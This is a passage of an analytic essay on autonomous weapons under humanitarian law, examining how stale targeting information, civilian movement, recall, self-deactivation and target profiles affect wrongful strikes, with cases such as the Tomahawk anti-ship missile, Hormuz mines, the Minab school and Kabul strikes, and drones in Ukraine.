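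As the circle grows, a commander can keep the weapon's search area the same and accept that the tanks may have left it, or enlarge the area to include everywhere the tanks could be, which also brings in more roads and villages. Old information about the target therefore tends to increase what the commander has to know about the surroundings.

The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the vehicle never stops and that nothing blocks its way. On a single road without junctions, the vehicle must be on a stretch of length 2*vt*, which is 10 km after ten minutes and 60 km after an hour. The uncertainty then grows in proportion to time, not to its square. *Decision Support for Time Critical Strike* (Silvia, 2005) presented a US Navy prototype that used geographic information to calculate the area of uncertainty around targets on land. For a fixed radar station, *v* is zero and the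 circle never grows. A ship on the open sea can go in any direction, but the circle may contain nothing else that the weapon could hit.

Civilians move too, and usually faster than tanks. If the search area has a radius of 5 km and civilian cars average 60 km/h, the staff would have to survey everything within 15 km of its centre to know every car that could be in the area ten minutes later. To know this for two hours later, they would have to survey everything within 125 km, which is not feasible. Beyond the first few minutes, they can only estimate how often civilians enter the area.

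### How often civilians arrive

Suppose that the search area contains no civilian vehicle that matches the target profile when the commander activates the munition, and that such vehicles, say tracked harvesters, then enter at random at an average rate of λ an hour. The chance that at least one enters within *t* hours is

*P* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

The table uses a rate of 0.2 harvesters an hour, or one every five hours on average, and shows the results next to the circle for a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h. Both figures are invented for illustration.

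| Time | Area where the target may be | Chance that at least one harvester has entered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 79 km² | 3% |
| 1 hour | 2,827 km² | 18% |
| 2 hours | 11,310 km² | 33% |
| 12 hours | 407,150 km² | 91% |

The chance of a wrongful strike is lower than the chance that a harvester arrives, because the munition might fail to detect the harvester or might already have dived on a tank. If matching tanks also arrive at random, at 0.8 an hour, the chance that a harvester arrives within two hours and before any tank is about 17%, roughly half the figure in the table. A commander who sends several munitions loses most of this reduction in risk, because the others keep searching after the first has struck.

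The risk depends on the rate at which matching civilian objects appear multiplied by the time the weapon is active, so a long activation isn't always riskier than a short one. A ship's missile defence far out at sea might encounter a matching civilian object only once in a thousand hours, in which case nine hours of activation would carry a risk of 0.9%. The commander in the valley would reach the same risk in under three minutes.

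Real traffic is less regular than the formula assumes. Farmers take their harvesters out in the morning and bring them back at dusk, and refugees travel in columns. The formula also leaves out people who match no target profile but are standing beside a tank when the munition dives. These people are likely to far outnumber the harvesters.

### Changes of purpose and legal status

A strike can be wrong even when the information about positions is perfect. A truck that soldiers requisitioned in the morning may be back with its owner by the afternoon, and a ceasefire can make an attack pointless without changing anything on the road. The truck has the same shape and the same hot engine as before, so a better camera would not show that it had been returned.

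The military advantage of a strike can also shrink while the target remains lawful. The ICRC points out that the wider military situation affects how much advantage an attacker may expect from destroying identical objects. Suppose the enemy tanks threaten a bridge that the commander's own troops need until three o'clock. Destroying a tank might then justify some danger to the family in a house by the road. If the troops finish crossing at two, the same strike gains much less, and the same danger may be excessive.

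Changes of this kind don't occur at a steady average rate, so the second formula is of little use for them. A ceasefire usually takes effect at an announced hour, and a commander who knows the hour can set the weapon to expire before it. Surrenders are harder to predict, and the attack may cause them. If two munitions destroy the first two tanks in a column, the remaining crews may climb out to surrender while a third munition is still circling.

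The ICRC holds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel an attack is a continuing one. This is a difficulty for Devitt's advance control directives. A directive can require the munition to stop if there is a ceasefire, but somebody still has to signal to the munition that a ceasefire is in effect.

### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

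The US Navy had to deal with ageing information in the 1970s, when it wanted to attack Soviet ships far beyond the horizon. Holland, a retired officer, writes in *Outlaw Shark* that a large warship's own sensors reached about 30 nautical miles and a submarine's about 10. The Navy's Harpoon missile had a range of about 60 miles. It flew to the target's reported position, turned on its seeker and attacked. This worked because a ship could not go far during such a short flight.

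The reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* lists the anti-ship version of the missile with a speed of 880 km/h and a range of 460 km, so a flight to its full range took about 31 minutes. A ship travelling at 30 knots covers 29 km in that time.

The missile's flight was often the smaller part of the delay. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a post on a naval history site, puts the time it took for sensor data to reach the firing ship at several hours in the early 1970s and usually less than an hour in the system that the Navy eventually used. In an experiment called Outlaw Shark, a computer in Naples relayed intelligence to a submarine in as little as six minutes after a detection. For a target that can make 30 knots and a missile that flies for 31 minutes, these delays make an enormous difference to the area where the ship may be:

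- With a report six minutes old, the area is about 3,800 km².
- With a report one hour old, it is about 22,500 km².
- With a report three hours old, it is about 120,000 km².

The Soviet navy used aircraft to spot targets and send corrections to its missiles in flight. American submarines depended on stealth, and their doctrine ruled out this method, according to Naval Gazing. The US Navy therefore had the missile search by itself. Holland says that the admiral in charge modelled the search on the scout bombers at the Battle of Midway, and that engineers at Johns Hopkins University worked out the search patterns in 1975. In a test in December 1976, a missile flew 175 nautical miles towards its target and then another 173 in a search pattern before it found the ship, 240 miles from the launch point. The missile had no link to a controller and, at the speed given above, would have been in the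 air for about 44 minutes.

The missile could also detect the target's radar, which reduced the risk of attacking the wrong ship as long as that radar was on, but identification remained difficult. *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, examined the project before the missile entered service. GAO drew on the Navy's evaluation of tests and exercises in 1978, which had found that the Navy's ability to detect, classify and target ships beyond the horizon was seriously limited. Ship identification was especially weak. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, the missile was apparently usable only at under 50 miles without targeting data from outside sources.

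Naval Gazing also describes a simulation from the 1980s. Of 139 missiles, 17 hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and 8 hit neutral ships, which leaves 61 that hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90% to hit the intended ship. Under the law of armed conflict, the 53 hits on other enemy ships may matter much less than they did to the Navy, because enemy warships are lawful targets, but the 8 hits on neutral ships, about one hit in ten, matter a great deal. The post doesn't identify the simulation or give the number of neutral ships in it, so these results don't establish the missile's real error rate.

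The missile entered service in 1982 and was out of service by the early 1990s. A history of the Tomahawk from the U.S. Naval Institute attributes this to the difficulty of identifying ships at several hundred miles and to how far a fast ship could move during the attack. The Soviet fleet also ceased to be a threat in those years, which would have weakened the case for any such missile.

### Mines in the Strait of Hormuz

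The Tomahawk's search ended when its fuel ran out. A mine needs no fuel to stay armed, so it can remain dangerous long after the war it was laid for, unless it has a working mechanism to disable it.

Iran laid dozens of mines in the main shipping lane of the Strait of Hormuz during its war with the United States in 2026, according to Axios' *Trump: Mines fully removed from Strait of Hormuz* (2026). By April the two countries had a ceasefire, but it had no effect on the mines. The Week's *Strait of Hormuz opening delayed because Iran can't find its own mines* (2026) reported that, according to US officials, Iran had laid them haphazardly without systematically recording their positions, and some had drifted. If so, Iran no longer knew where its own weapons were, let alone what might set them off. The officials were describing an enemy, so their account calls for some caution, but the long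 search that followed is consistent with it.

The lost mines also limited what Iran could offer in negotiations. Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* suggests that talks in Islamabad struggled partly because Iran could not easily remove them. In the summer Iran agreed to clear the mines, but the agreement collapsed and the mines stayed in the water. They also gave Iran leverage, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was deliberate.

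Clearing a minefield takes far longer than laying one. In April, experts told Toropin and McHugh (2026) that the work could take months. In June, five Western maritime security sources estimated that it could continue for 40 to 50 days after a deal before many shippers and insurers felt safe (Saul, 2026, *Scouring the Strait of Hormuz for mines could take weeks*). American underwater drones found more than 100 suspicious objects. On 27 August, the US commander in the region announced that his forces had cleared the established shipping lanes, four and a half months after they began preparing to do so. The same day, the Joint Maritime Information Center warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near those lanes (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz*).

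About 138 vessels a day passed through the strait in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that one vessel in a thousand comes close enough to set off a particular mine. The chance that a vessel has set it off is then 13% after a day, 62% after a week and 98% after 30 days. Unless civilian ships stay away from a busy strait, one will eventually come close enough to set off a mine there.

Many ships stayed away, which also put information about traffic out of date. In late August 2026 traffic was still far below its 2025 level, partly because of the mines. A planner who estimated the danger from peacetime traffic would have overestimated the number of ships at first, and might then have underestimated it when shipping companies began to return.

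### Loitering munitions

A loitering munition is active for much less time than a mine but can cover a much larger area. The Harpy NG can search for radars for nine hours, about 17 times as long as the Tomahawk anti-ship missile takes to fly its full range. In nine hours, a vehicle carrying a radar at 30 km/h could move 270 km from its last reported position.

Few civilian objects transmit signals like those of an air-defence radar, so the rate of false matches may be low, and the nine hours are less worrying than they would be for a weapon that responds to hot engines. But the number of people near the radar can change considerably in that time. Between six in the morning and three in the afternoon, a village street can fill with schoolchildren, empty and fill again. A commander who knew at dawn that nobody was near the radar would know very little about who was there at noon.

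Unlike a mine, the munition must come down when its fuel or battery runs out. This puts a firm limit on how old the commander's information can get before a strike, even if every timer fails. But a warhead that fails to explode on landing may still be dangerous to whoever finds it.

### Live updates

A live update replaces an old observation with a new one. In January 2015, the US Navy fired a Tomahawk missile that flew a pre-planned route until a surveillance aircraft sent it new information about a moving ship through a control centre in California. The missile then hit the ship, according to C4ISRNET (2015). The version in service since 2004 can switch by satellite to any of 15 preset targets or to new coordinates, according to *Tomahawk*, a page from the Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR).

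With continuous updates, the circle around the target hardly grows. But an update covers only what the observer was looking at, and an aircraft tracking an enemy ship may miss a fishing boat behind it. In the 2015 test, people had picked the ship, so the test shows how well a guided missile can follow a chosen target but little about a weapon that has to find its own.

### Recall

Recall lets the user act on news that no sensor on the weapon could pick up, such as a surrender or a ceasefire. Someone first has to learn the news, decide what to do and send a signal to the weapon. Suppose the tank crews surrender at 2.00, a scout reports it at 2.04, the commander decides at 2.06, and the munition receives the order at 2.07. Without recall, the crews would have been in danger until the munition expired at 3.00. Recall cuts that hour to seven minutes if the scout is there and the radio link works.

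How long recall takes matters as much as whether a weapon can be recalled. A recall that takes seven minutes is a great improvement for a munition that circles for hours, but useless for one that strikes two minutes after activation.

Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that states should reconsider any blanket requirement that people approve each attack or be able to override the weapon at any time. A weapon that learns from large amounts of data might one day comply with the law better without such control, and Hua fears that a strict rule would sacrifice a way of reducing civilian deaths. This argument has some force where the weapon has more recent information than its user, for example about a bus that has just turned into the road. It has little force for a ceasefire, because software that recognises tanks well still cannot tell from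 an image of a tank that the war has ended.

### Self-deactivation

Self-deactivation limits how long a mistake can continue, and works without a radio link. A weapon can deactivate itself by blowing itself up, disabling its own trigger, or depending on a part, such as a battery, that eventually runs down. The ICRC also wants a backup mechanism that stops the weapon from working once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched.

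A timer cannot detect when the purpose of an attack ends, so the commander has to guess in advance how many hours that purpose will last. If the commander sets a munition to search for tanks for two hours and the crews surrender after one, they remain in danger for the second hour. A shorter setting reduces this danger but gives the munition less time to find the tanks.

Timers also fail. Suppose an army scatters 1,000 mines with timers that work 99% of the time. About ten mines will remain active, and since nobody knows which ten, a clearance team has to treat all 1,000 as live. The failure rate that matters is the one after months in mud or salt water, which may be quite different from the rate in a factory test. Even with a perfect timer, the commander would know no more about the period before it runs out.

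### How long an activation can safely last

A commander can turn the arrival formula round to find the longest activation that keeps the chance of a civilian arrival below a chosen limit *p*:

*t* = −ln(1 − *p*) / λ.

At 0.2 harvesters an hour, a limit of 5% allows about 15 minutes and a limit of 1% allows three minutes. At 0.01 an hour, the 5% limit allows about five hours. The law does not set a value for *p*, so a commander would have to justify one from the importance of the target and what else could destroy it.

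Staff have to estimate the arrival rate from observation, and low rates take a long time to establish. If they watch the valley for *T* hours and see no harvester, they can rule out rates above roughly 3/*T* an hour with 95% confidence. To support a two-hour activation with at most a 1% chance of an arrival, they need to show that the rate is no more than 0.005 an hour, which takes about 600 hours (25 days) of watching without seeing a harvester. By then the harvest may be over, or the front may have moved and sent refugees down the road, and the estimate would no longer apply. Staff could combine observations from several valleys if they had good reason to think the valleys similar.

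Direct tests of the weapon would be better evidence. An army could fly unarmed munitions over real roads and record every object that would have triggered a strike. Observers on the ground would identify each object and record who was near it. Plotting the share of mistaken strikes against the age of the last survey would show how quickly mistakes increase for that weapon in that kind of place. In a separate exercise, staff could stage surrenders at unannounced times and measure how long recalling the munition takes, with and without jamming.

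Such tests should avoid the flaws that GAO criticised in the Navy's trials of the Tomahawk targeting system, which had no specific criteria for success, took place in a structured environment and depended heavily on the scenario. GAO recommended that the Navy set criteria and simulate more realistic conditions, using the situations in which it was most likely to need the missiles. A single figure for all weapons is also unlikely. National Academies Press' *Weapons*, an appendix to a study of military networks, treats the acceptable age of targeting data as varying with the kind of target.

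Tests like these could support a time limit based on how vehicles move and when civilians arrive, but a commander could not use them to predict when the enemy will surrender. To allow for a surrender, the commander has to rely on a short activation or a fast recall, and needs both if the enemy is close to giving up.

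## Environment: what can be known about the place and the people in it

A short activation helps the commander only if the assessment of the valley was right at the start. The assessment may be wrong because the information is old, but staff can also misjudge a place they surveyed that morning.

The commander needs to know who lives along the road, when they go to and from the fields, and whether anyone has taken in refugees. The staff have to find the hospitals, schools and other protected sites. They also have to know where friendly patrols are, because the munition cannot distinguish friendly from enemy soldiers standing next to a tank. Terrain and weather affect both the people and the weapon. A steep valley can block the radio link, fog can hide the outline of a harvester, and walls on both sides of a street can make a blast deadlier. The enemy may also have put jammers, decoys or smoke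 along the road to make the sensors fail.

The planner of an air strike on one building needs these facts only for that building and its neighbours. The user of a munition that searches within a radius of 5 km needs them for about 79 km², because the munition might dive anywhere in that area. The user also has to know people's habits, because a family that is at home when the staff look may be on the road when the tank arrives.

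### Where the knowledge comes from

Drones and aircraft give the most current view, but they mostly record roofs, roads and fields. Suppose a family of five lives in a farmhouse and each person spends a tenth of the day outdoors. If they come and go independently, a drone that passes over once has a 59% chance of recording nobody. After four passes at well-separated times, that chance is still 12%. Passes close together help less, because a family asleep during one pass is probably still asleep during the next. A village can also look empty because its people have heard the drone and hidden.

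Satellites reach places that drones cannot, but analysts have to choose where to look. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US military, had long concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea rather than on Iran's navy, according to The New York Times (2026). If a war suddenly makes a neglected site important, the file on it is likely to be old.

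Intercepted calls and phone locations can reveal people a camera misses. But small children carry no phones, and adults' phones may be switched off or out of power, so a lack of phone signals is poor evidence that a village is empty. A phone's location also doesn't show who is holding it.

Armed forces keep much of what they know about fixed sites in databases. The main American target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

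A *no-strike list* records hospitals, embassies and other places that an armed force must not attack, but it protects only the places that somebody has entered correctly. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its former address. According to The New York Times, military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Staff usually trust information more when several sources agree, but databases that share an old entry do not confirm it independently.

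A patrol can knock on doors and learn things that no sensor records, such as who sleeps in the barn. But enemy positions limit where it can go, and it cannot stay in every place it visits. Local informants can reach more places, though they may pass on rumours or have a grudge against a neighbour.

The enemy can make several of these sources unreliable at once. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing (sending false signals), other deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the dangers of autonomous weapons in war, and concludes that these weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. Deception can undermine even correct knowledge of the valley. The commander may know that a family lives in a certain house but expect no strike there, because a tank crew would have no reason to stop beside it. A decoy tank in the yard could draw a strike anyway.

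### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A U.S. Senate letter (2026), signed by 25 senators, cites reports that at least 175 people were killed, including about 120 children, while Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults.

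The building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. The New York Times established from satellite images that it had been fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances had been opened, and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. According to preliminary findings described to reporters by people briefed on the military's investigation, the DIA's data still labelled the building a military target, and officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, used outdated DIA data to create the coordinates.

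According to the senators, who were relying on press reports, an American analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the entry. Kaine (2026), one of the senators, complained in a separate letter that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target. The military as a whole thus had this information for almost seven years, but nobody who knew about the school told the people who set the coordinates. This shows a weakness in the view that the chain of command can hold the information.

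Later checks did not find the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the final 24 to 48 hours, and would normally have asked for a computer comparison of satellite images only if they noticed something odd. New walls and a separate entrance were visible, but a reviewer who did not compare current images with older ones had little reason to doubt the label. American doctrine also provides for an optional check of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

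The most damaging allegation is that senior commanders knew how poor their information was. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July 2026, cites sources who said that critical databases carried warnings about severely outdated intelligence on potential targets. According to these sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" while rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. If this is right, the commanders could not claim they had no way of knowing about the problem. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

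Accounts of the role of software have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review blamed overreliance on AI as well as flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The two accounts are compatible, because people failed to correct the entry and faster target selection may have left them less time to discover it. An AI-enabled system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. At an illustrative error rate of one in 200, reviewers would have had five mistakes to find that day.

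The full findings might still change this account. The investigating officer submitted a first version to Central Command in April. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon would not release the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

### The car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, American staff had live video of Kabul but were wrong about the people they were watching. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 Americans. A strike cell in Qatar was looking for a member of ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, who it believed was about to carry out another attack there. Its staff watched a white car for about eight hours and came to believe that the driver was the attacker. He was an aid worker, and the missile they fired at the car killed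 ten civilians, seven of them children.

The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. He found no violation of the law of war. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that he attributed the deaths to errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The review also found that the staff had missed evidence that children were at the site two minutes before the launch.

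According to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, the inspector general pointed out that he had weeks to go through data that the strike cell had to judge within hours. This is fair to the people involved, but the strike also shows how little a live camera guarantees, because the relevant images existed before the launch and nobody recognised what was in them in time. CBS News noted that the full report was still classified when the inspector general presented it, so outsiders could not check his reasoning against the video.

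### What these strikes can show about autonomous weapons

None of these strikes involved an autonomous weapon. People chose the buildings in Belgrade and Minab and the car in Kabul, and the weapons hit those targets. The cases cannot show how often an autonomous weapon would strike the wrong thing. They are not a fair sample of strikes directed by people either, because investigators examine disasters most closely.

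The user of an autonomous weapon gets information about an area from the same agencies, files and cameras as the user of any other weapon. Suppose the commander tells the staff to exclude everything within 200 metres of a school from the search area. If the database lists a school as a barracks, the munition will search right up to its walls, even though the instruction was sensible and the staff followed it.

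A supporter of autonomous weapons could draw the opposite lesson from Minab. A missile sent to fixed coordinates hits whatever is there, whereas a weapon that searched for missile launchers would probably have found none at the school and would not have struck. This is an advantage where the danger comes from outdated information about a building. It would not have helped in Kabul, where a target profile for a white car would have matched the aid worker's car. And if a launcher had been parked against the school wall in Minab, the weapon could have struck a lawful target without its user knowing about the children on the other side.

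### Losing contact where fresh information matters most

An army with a good radio link and a drone overhead can usually let an operator choose the target. It has more reason to use an autonomous weapon when jamming or distance prevents this, or when events move too fast for an operator. The link that carries orders to the weapon also carries pictures back, so if jamming cuts it, the commander loses both control of the weapon and the best view of the area, and has to rely on what the staff learned beforehand.

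The commander may still have some sources of information. A jammer in the valley might block the munition's link but leave a scout's field telephone working. The scout could report that a bus had arrived, but the commander could not pass the warning to the munition. Distance is often worse than jamming, because a force far behind enemy lines may have neither a link nor a scout. Radio waves travel poorly through seawater, so an underwater vehicle may be out of contact for most of a patrol. During a fast missile attack, a ship's crew may have an excellent radar picture but too little time to act on it.

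Arkin and Schmitt would expect the weapon's own sensors to replace some of the missing information. *Known Unknowns*, a 2021 report by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) on data problems in military autonomy, gives reasons for caution. Battlefields are harsh, change quickly and contain opponents who try to deceive sensors, so conditions there will always vary more than the data engineers use to build and test a system. Users can know that this mismatch will cause failures without being able to predict the particular failure. In the valley, the first explosion might fill the air with smoke, set a barn alight and send people running across the road, so that the munition's surroundings no longer resemble anything in its tests.

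Jamming and distance make this problem harder, because the places an army cannot observe before an attack are also places where it cannot easily collect test data. It may have thousands of images of tanks on its own training grounds but hardly any of farm machines parked in the enemy's valley at harvest time.

### Evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best recent test of what armies do when they lose contact, because both sides jam radio links along much of the front. Much of what people there call autonomy begins only after a person has chosen the target. With *terminal guidance*, a pilot flies a small attack drone by video and marks a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps the drone on course if the picture disappears. This does not make the drone an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

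Terminal guidance spread quickly in 2025. That July, the drone software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits. A CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, published in March 2025, estimated that such technology raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. This is strong evidence that software can complete an attack despite jamming. But these figures measure whether the drone reached the target the pilot had chosen, and do not include people hurt nearby.

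The pilot of such a drone still has recent knowledge of the vehicle and the road around it. At 100 km/h, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, although a cyclist might ride up in that time. If the drone instead searched on its own for 20 minutes after losing contact, it might find a vehicle that no person had seen, in a village the pilot had never looked at.

There is less evidence that drones in Ukraine select their own targets. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone called the V2U could use AI to search for and select targets. The drone also navigated by comparing its camera images with stored images of the ground. The agency had an interest in describing the enemy's weapons as threatening. It could tell from examining the electronics that the drone had a powerful processor, but not how often Russian crews let it select targets.

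Ukraine's best-known case is also ambiguous. On 1 June 2025, its security service attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries. The service reported that some drones lost their signal and completed the mission using AI along planned routes. It is unclear from this whether software selected an aircraft or only continued towards one that the planners had already chosen. In either case, the environment was unusually favourable compared with a valley full of farms. The bombers were military objectives by nature, they stood on guarded airfields that satellites photograph regularly, and Ukraine had spent about a year and a half preparing the attack.

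The small drone crews that CSIS described in 2026 still included a commander who decided on the attack, which suggests that people still usually selected the targets. Claims that autonomous weapons have already been shown to work in Ukraine are therefore often based on the success of terminal guidance, where a pilot still has to answer the hardest question about the environment.

An army can sometimes keep live control of a drone despite jamming. Both sides fly drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, and radio jamming cannot interrupt the signal in the cable. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but as long as it holds, the pilot can see the road and break off the attack. A commander with such a drone within reach of the valley would need a good reason to use the unsupervised munition instead, because the law requires feasible precautions in the choice of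 weapon.

Live video does not ensure that a drone pilot will show restraint. UN human rights monitors reported that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other type of weapon, even though pilots generally controlled them by video. Some of the attacks may have been deliberate, so the finding does not measure how often pilots misjudged a place. It still makes live control a poor benchmark for acceptable harm, which supports the case for comparing autonomous weapons with actual human conduct.

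### Sea, desert and air

The user of an autonomous weapon can know much more about some areas than about a farming valley. Nobody lives on the open sea, and there are no houses to keep people out of sight. Ships are large, and most merchant vessels broadcast their identity and position by radio, so staff can compare the broadcasts with what their radar detects. In a stretch of ocean a few hundred kilometres across, they may be able to account for every vessel.

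This advantage depends on there being few civilians there, and it disappears in busy waters such as the Strait of Hormuz. Small fishing boats may carry no transmitter, and crews can switch a transmitter off or broadcast a false position. A naval commander therefore has to know the local traffic.

Deserts, Schmitt's example of a place where a crude weapon might be lawful, offer long views and little cover. But average population density can be misleading, because herders, traders and refugees tend to follow the same few tracks and stop at the same wells as military vehicles. A desert with one inhabitant per 10 km² could still have 50 people at its only well when a tank crew stops there for water.

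Air defence is the strongest counterexample. A ship defending itself against missiles uses its own radar to scan the surrounding sky continuously, and it doesn't depend on a link to a distant operator that an enemy could cut. The crew has current information about an object's position and speed when the weapon fires, and few civilian objects behave like an incoming missile. Debris may still fall on people or ships below, but a crew on the open sea can usually see whether anyone is there.

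The same kind of weapon is much harder to use near an airport. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had not correctly realigned its radar after moving the unit, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from the wrong direction. Before firing, the crew also failed to get a message through to its command centre, which could have corrected the error. A person decided to fire, so this too was not an autonomous strike, but it shows that knowing a weapon is for air defence is not enough to judge whether its user knows the environment.

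### Records that would show how often the picture is wrong

The best-known mistakes cannot establish an error rate, and official figures are not much better. In May 2026 Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used against Iran, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). He also said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars, a British monitoring group, had recorded hundreds of incidents in which civilians were reportedly harmed. Neither count gives an error rate, because Cooper's reflects how seldom the military investigated, and the incidents Airwars recorded could include lawful attacks based on accurate information.

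According to The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general noted that the military had stopped funding a database it was building to track civilian harm, which could have been used to verify such reports. The Pentagon abandoned the project in 2025, and during that year its centre for civilian protection shrank from 40 staff to nine. The remaining staff developed an AI assistant that, in an Army exercise, cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97%. This could be very useful in a fast campaign, but the figure measures only speed. To find out whether the assessments are accurate, someone has to compare them with what was on the ground.

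To produce useful records, staff would write down before each strike or activation how many civilians they expected in the area, which protected sites they knew of, and when and how they had last checked. Afterwards, people outside the chain of command would use images, hospital records and interviews with survivors to establish who and what had been there. They would have to investigate a random sample of attacks, including those that nobody complained about, because otherwise the records would miss mistakes in places that no journalist or monitoring group could reach.

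A prompt review matters too, because evidence disappears. After a notable strike, DIA analysts normally examine all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered that review for Minab. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. But Central Command restricted access to what investigators had learned from interviews, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not easily learn from the mistake.

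Armed forces could test their target files in peacetime. An auditor might draw 300 entries at random and check each one against recent images and public maps. If all 300 were right, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the whole file was wrong. A list of 1,000 targets could still contain ten errors, so even a perfect result would not justify skipping the final checks. Such an audit might well have caught the entry for Minab, since public information showed a school at the site.

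For autonomous weapons, the records would also have to include the time of the last contact and whatever the sensors recorded before the strike. The sensor recording is hard to recover from the attacks in which the user knew least, because a munition that has lost its link cannot transmit its images and the explosion destroys its memory. Unless another drone films the strike or an investigator reaches the site, the commander may never find out who was standing beside the target.

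## Objectives: whether the weapon's target description matches what the commander means

Even if a scout has counted everyone in the valley and nothing has changed since, the commander still needs to know whether the munition will dive on a tank, a harvester or nothing. That depends on how closely the weapon's settings match what the commander wants, and on how well its sensors and software apply those settings to whatever is on the road.

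### From purpose to sensor match

The commander wants to keep the enemy company away from a bridge until friendly troops have crossed it. No setting in the munition's software corresponds to that purpose, so the commander selects the closest option, "tanks". The munition could then attack a tank that has permanently broken down, although destroying it would do little to protect the bridge. It will also ignore the fuel lorry that the whole company depends on, because the lorry is not a tank.

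Engineers have already turned "tank" into a target profile of things a sensor can measure. Article 36 calls these a proxy for the target and says the weapon "simply attacks the source of certain patterns of sensor data". A heat sensor detects a tank as a large warm patch of roughly the right shape. The profile leaves out everything the sensor cannot measure, including whose soldiers are inside, and matches anything else that produces a similar patch.

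The munition then has to match the profile to a real object through dust, rain or leaves, from whatever angle it approaches. A tank that has stood with its engine off since morning may be too cool to match. A harvester might match from the front but not from the side.

A better camera helps only with this matching. The munition could match a crude profile perfectly and still destroy the harvester, and even a perfect profile of a tank would include the one that has broken down. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) similarly separates reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or how well someone can say what it will do in a particular situation.

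Article 36 points out that the gap between the commander's intent and the weapon's target profile also matters more the longer the weapon operates and the more varied the objects around it are. A munition that has hit ten out of ten tanks on a firing range with nothing else on it has had little chance to hit the wrong thing.

### Tanks, trucks and people

A tank is fairly easy to describe because the features a sensor can measure are closely tied to what makes it a lawful target. Its tracks, turret and gun are there for fighting, and the enemy cannot remove them without losing the use of the tank. A truck requisitioned by soldiers has no such features, because only its use makes it a target. An engineer could add conditions to the description, such as armed men in the back, but guards with rifles also ride on food aid trucks.

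In July 2026, a Russian drone sent against a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), drawing on reporting by The New York Times, says that the drone carried software trained to identify propane tanks and that Ukrainian investigators found no antenna or other link to an operator in the wreckage. If the investigators are right, this is better evidence of a drone selecting its own target than the earlier reports about the V2U. Even if the drone had hit the propane tanks, the attack would have been questionable, because a tank that supplies an army looks just like one that heats people's homes.

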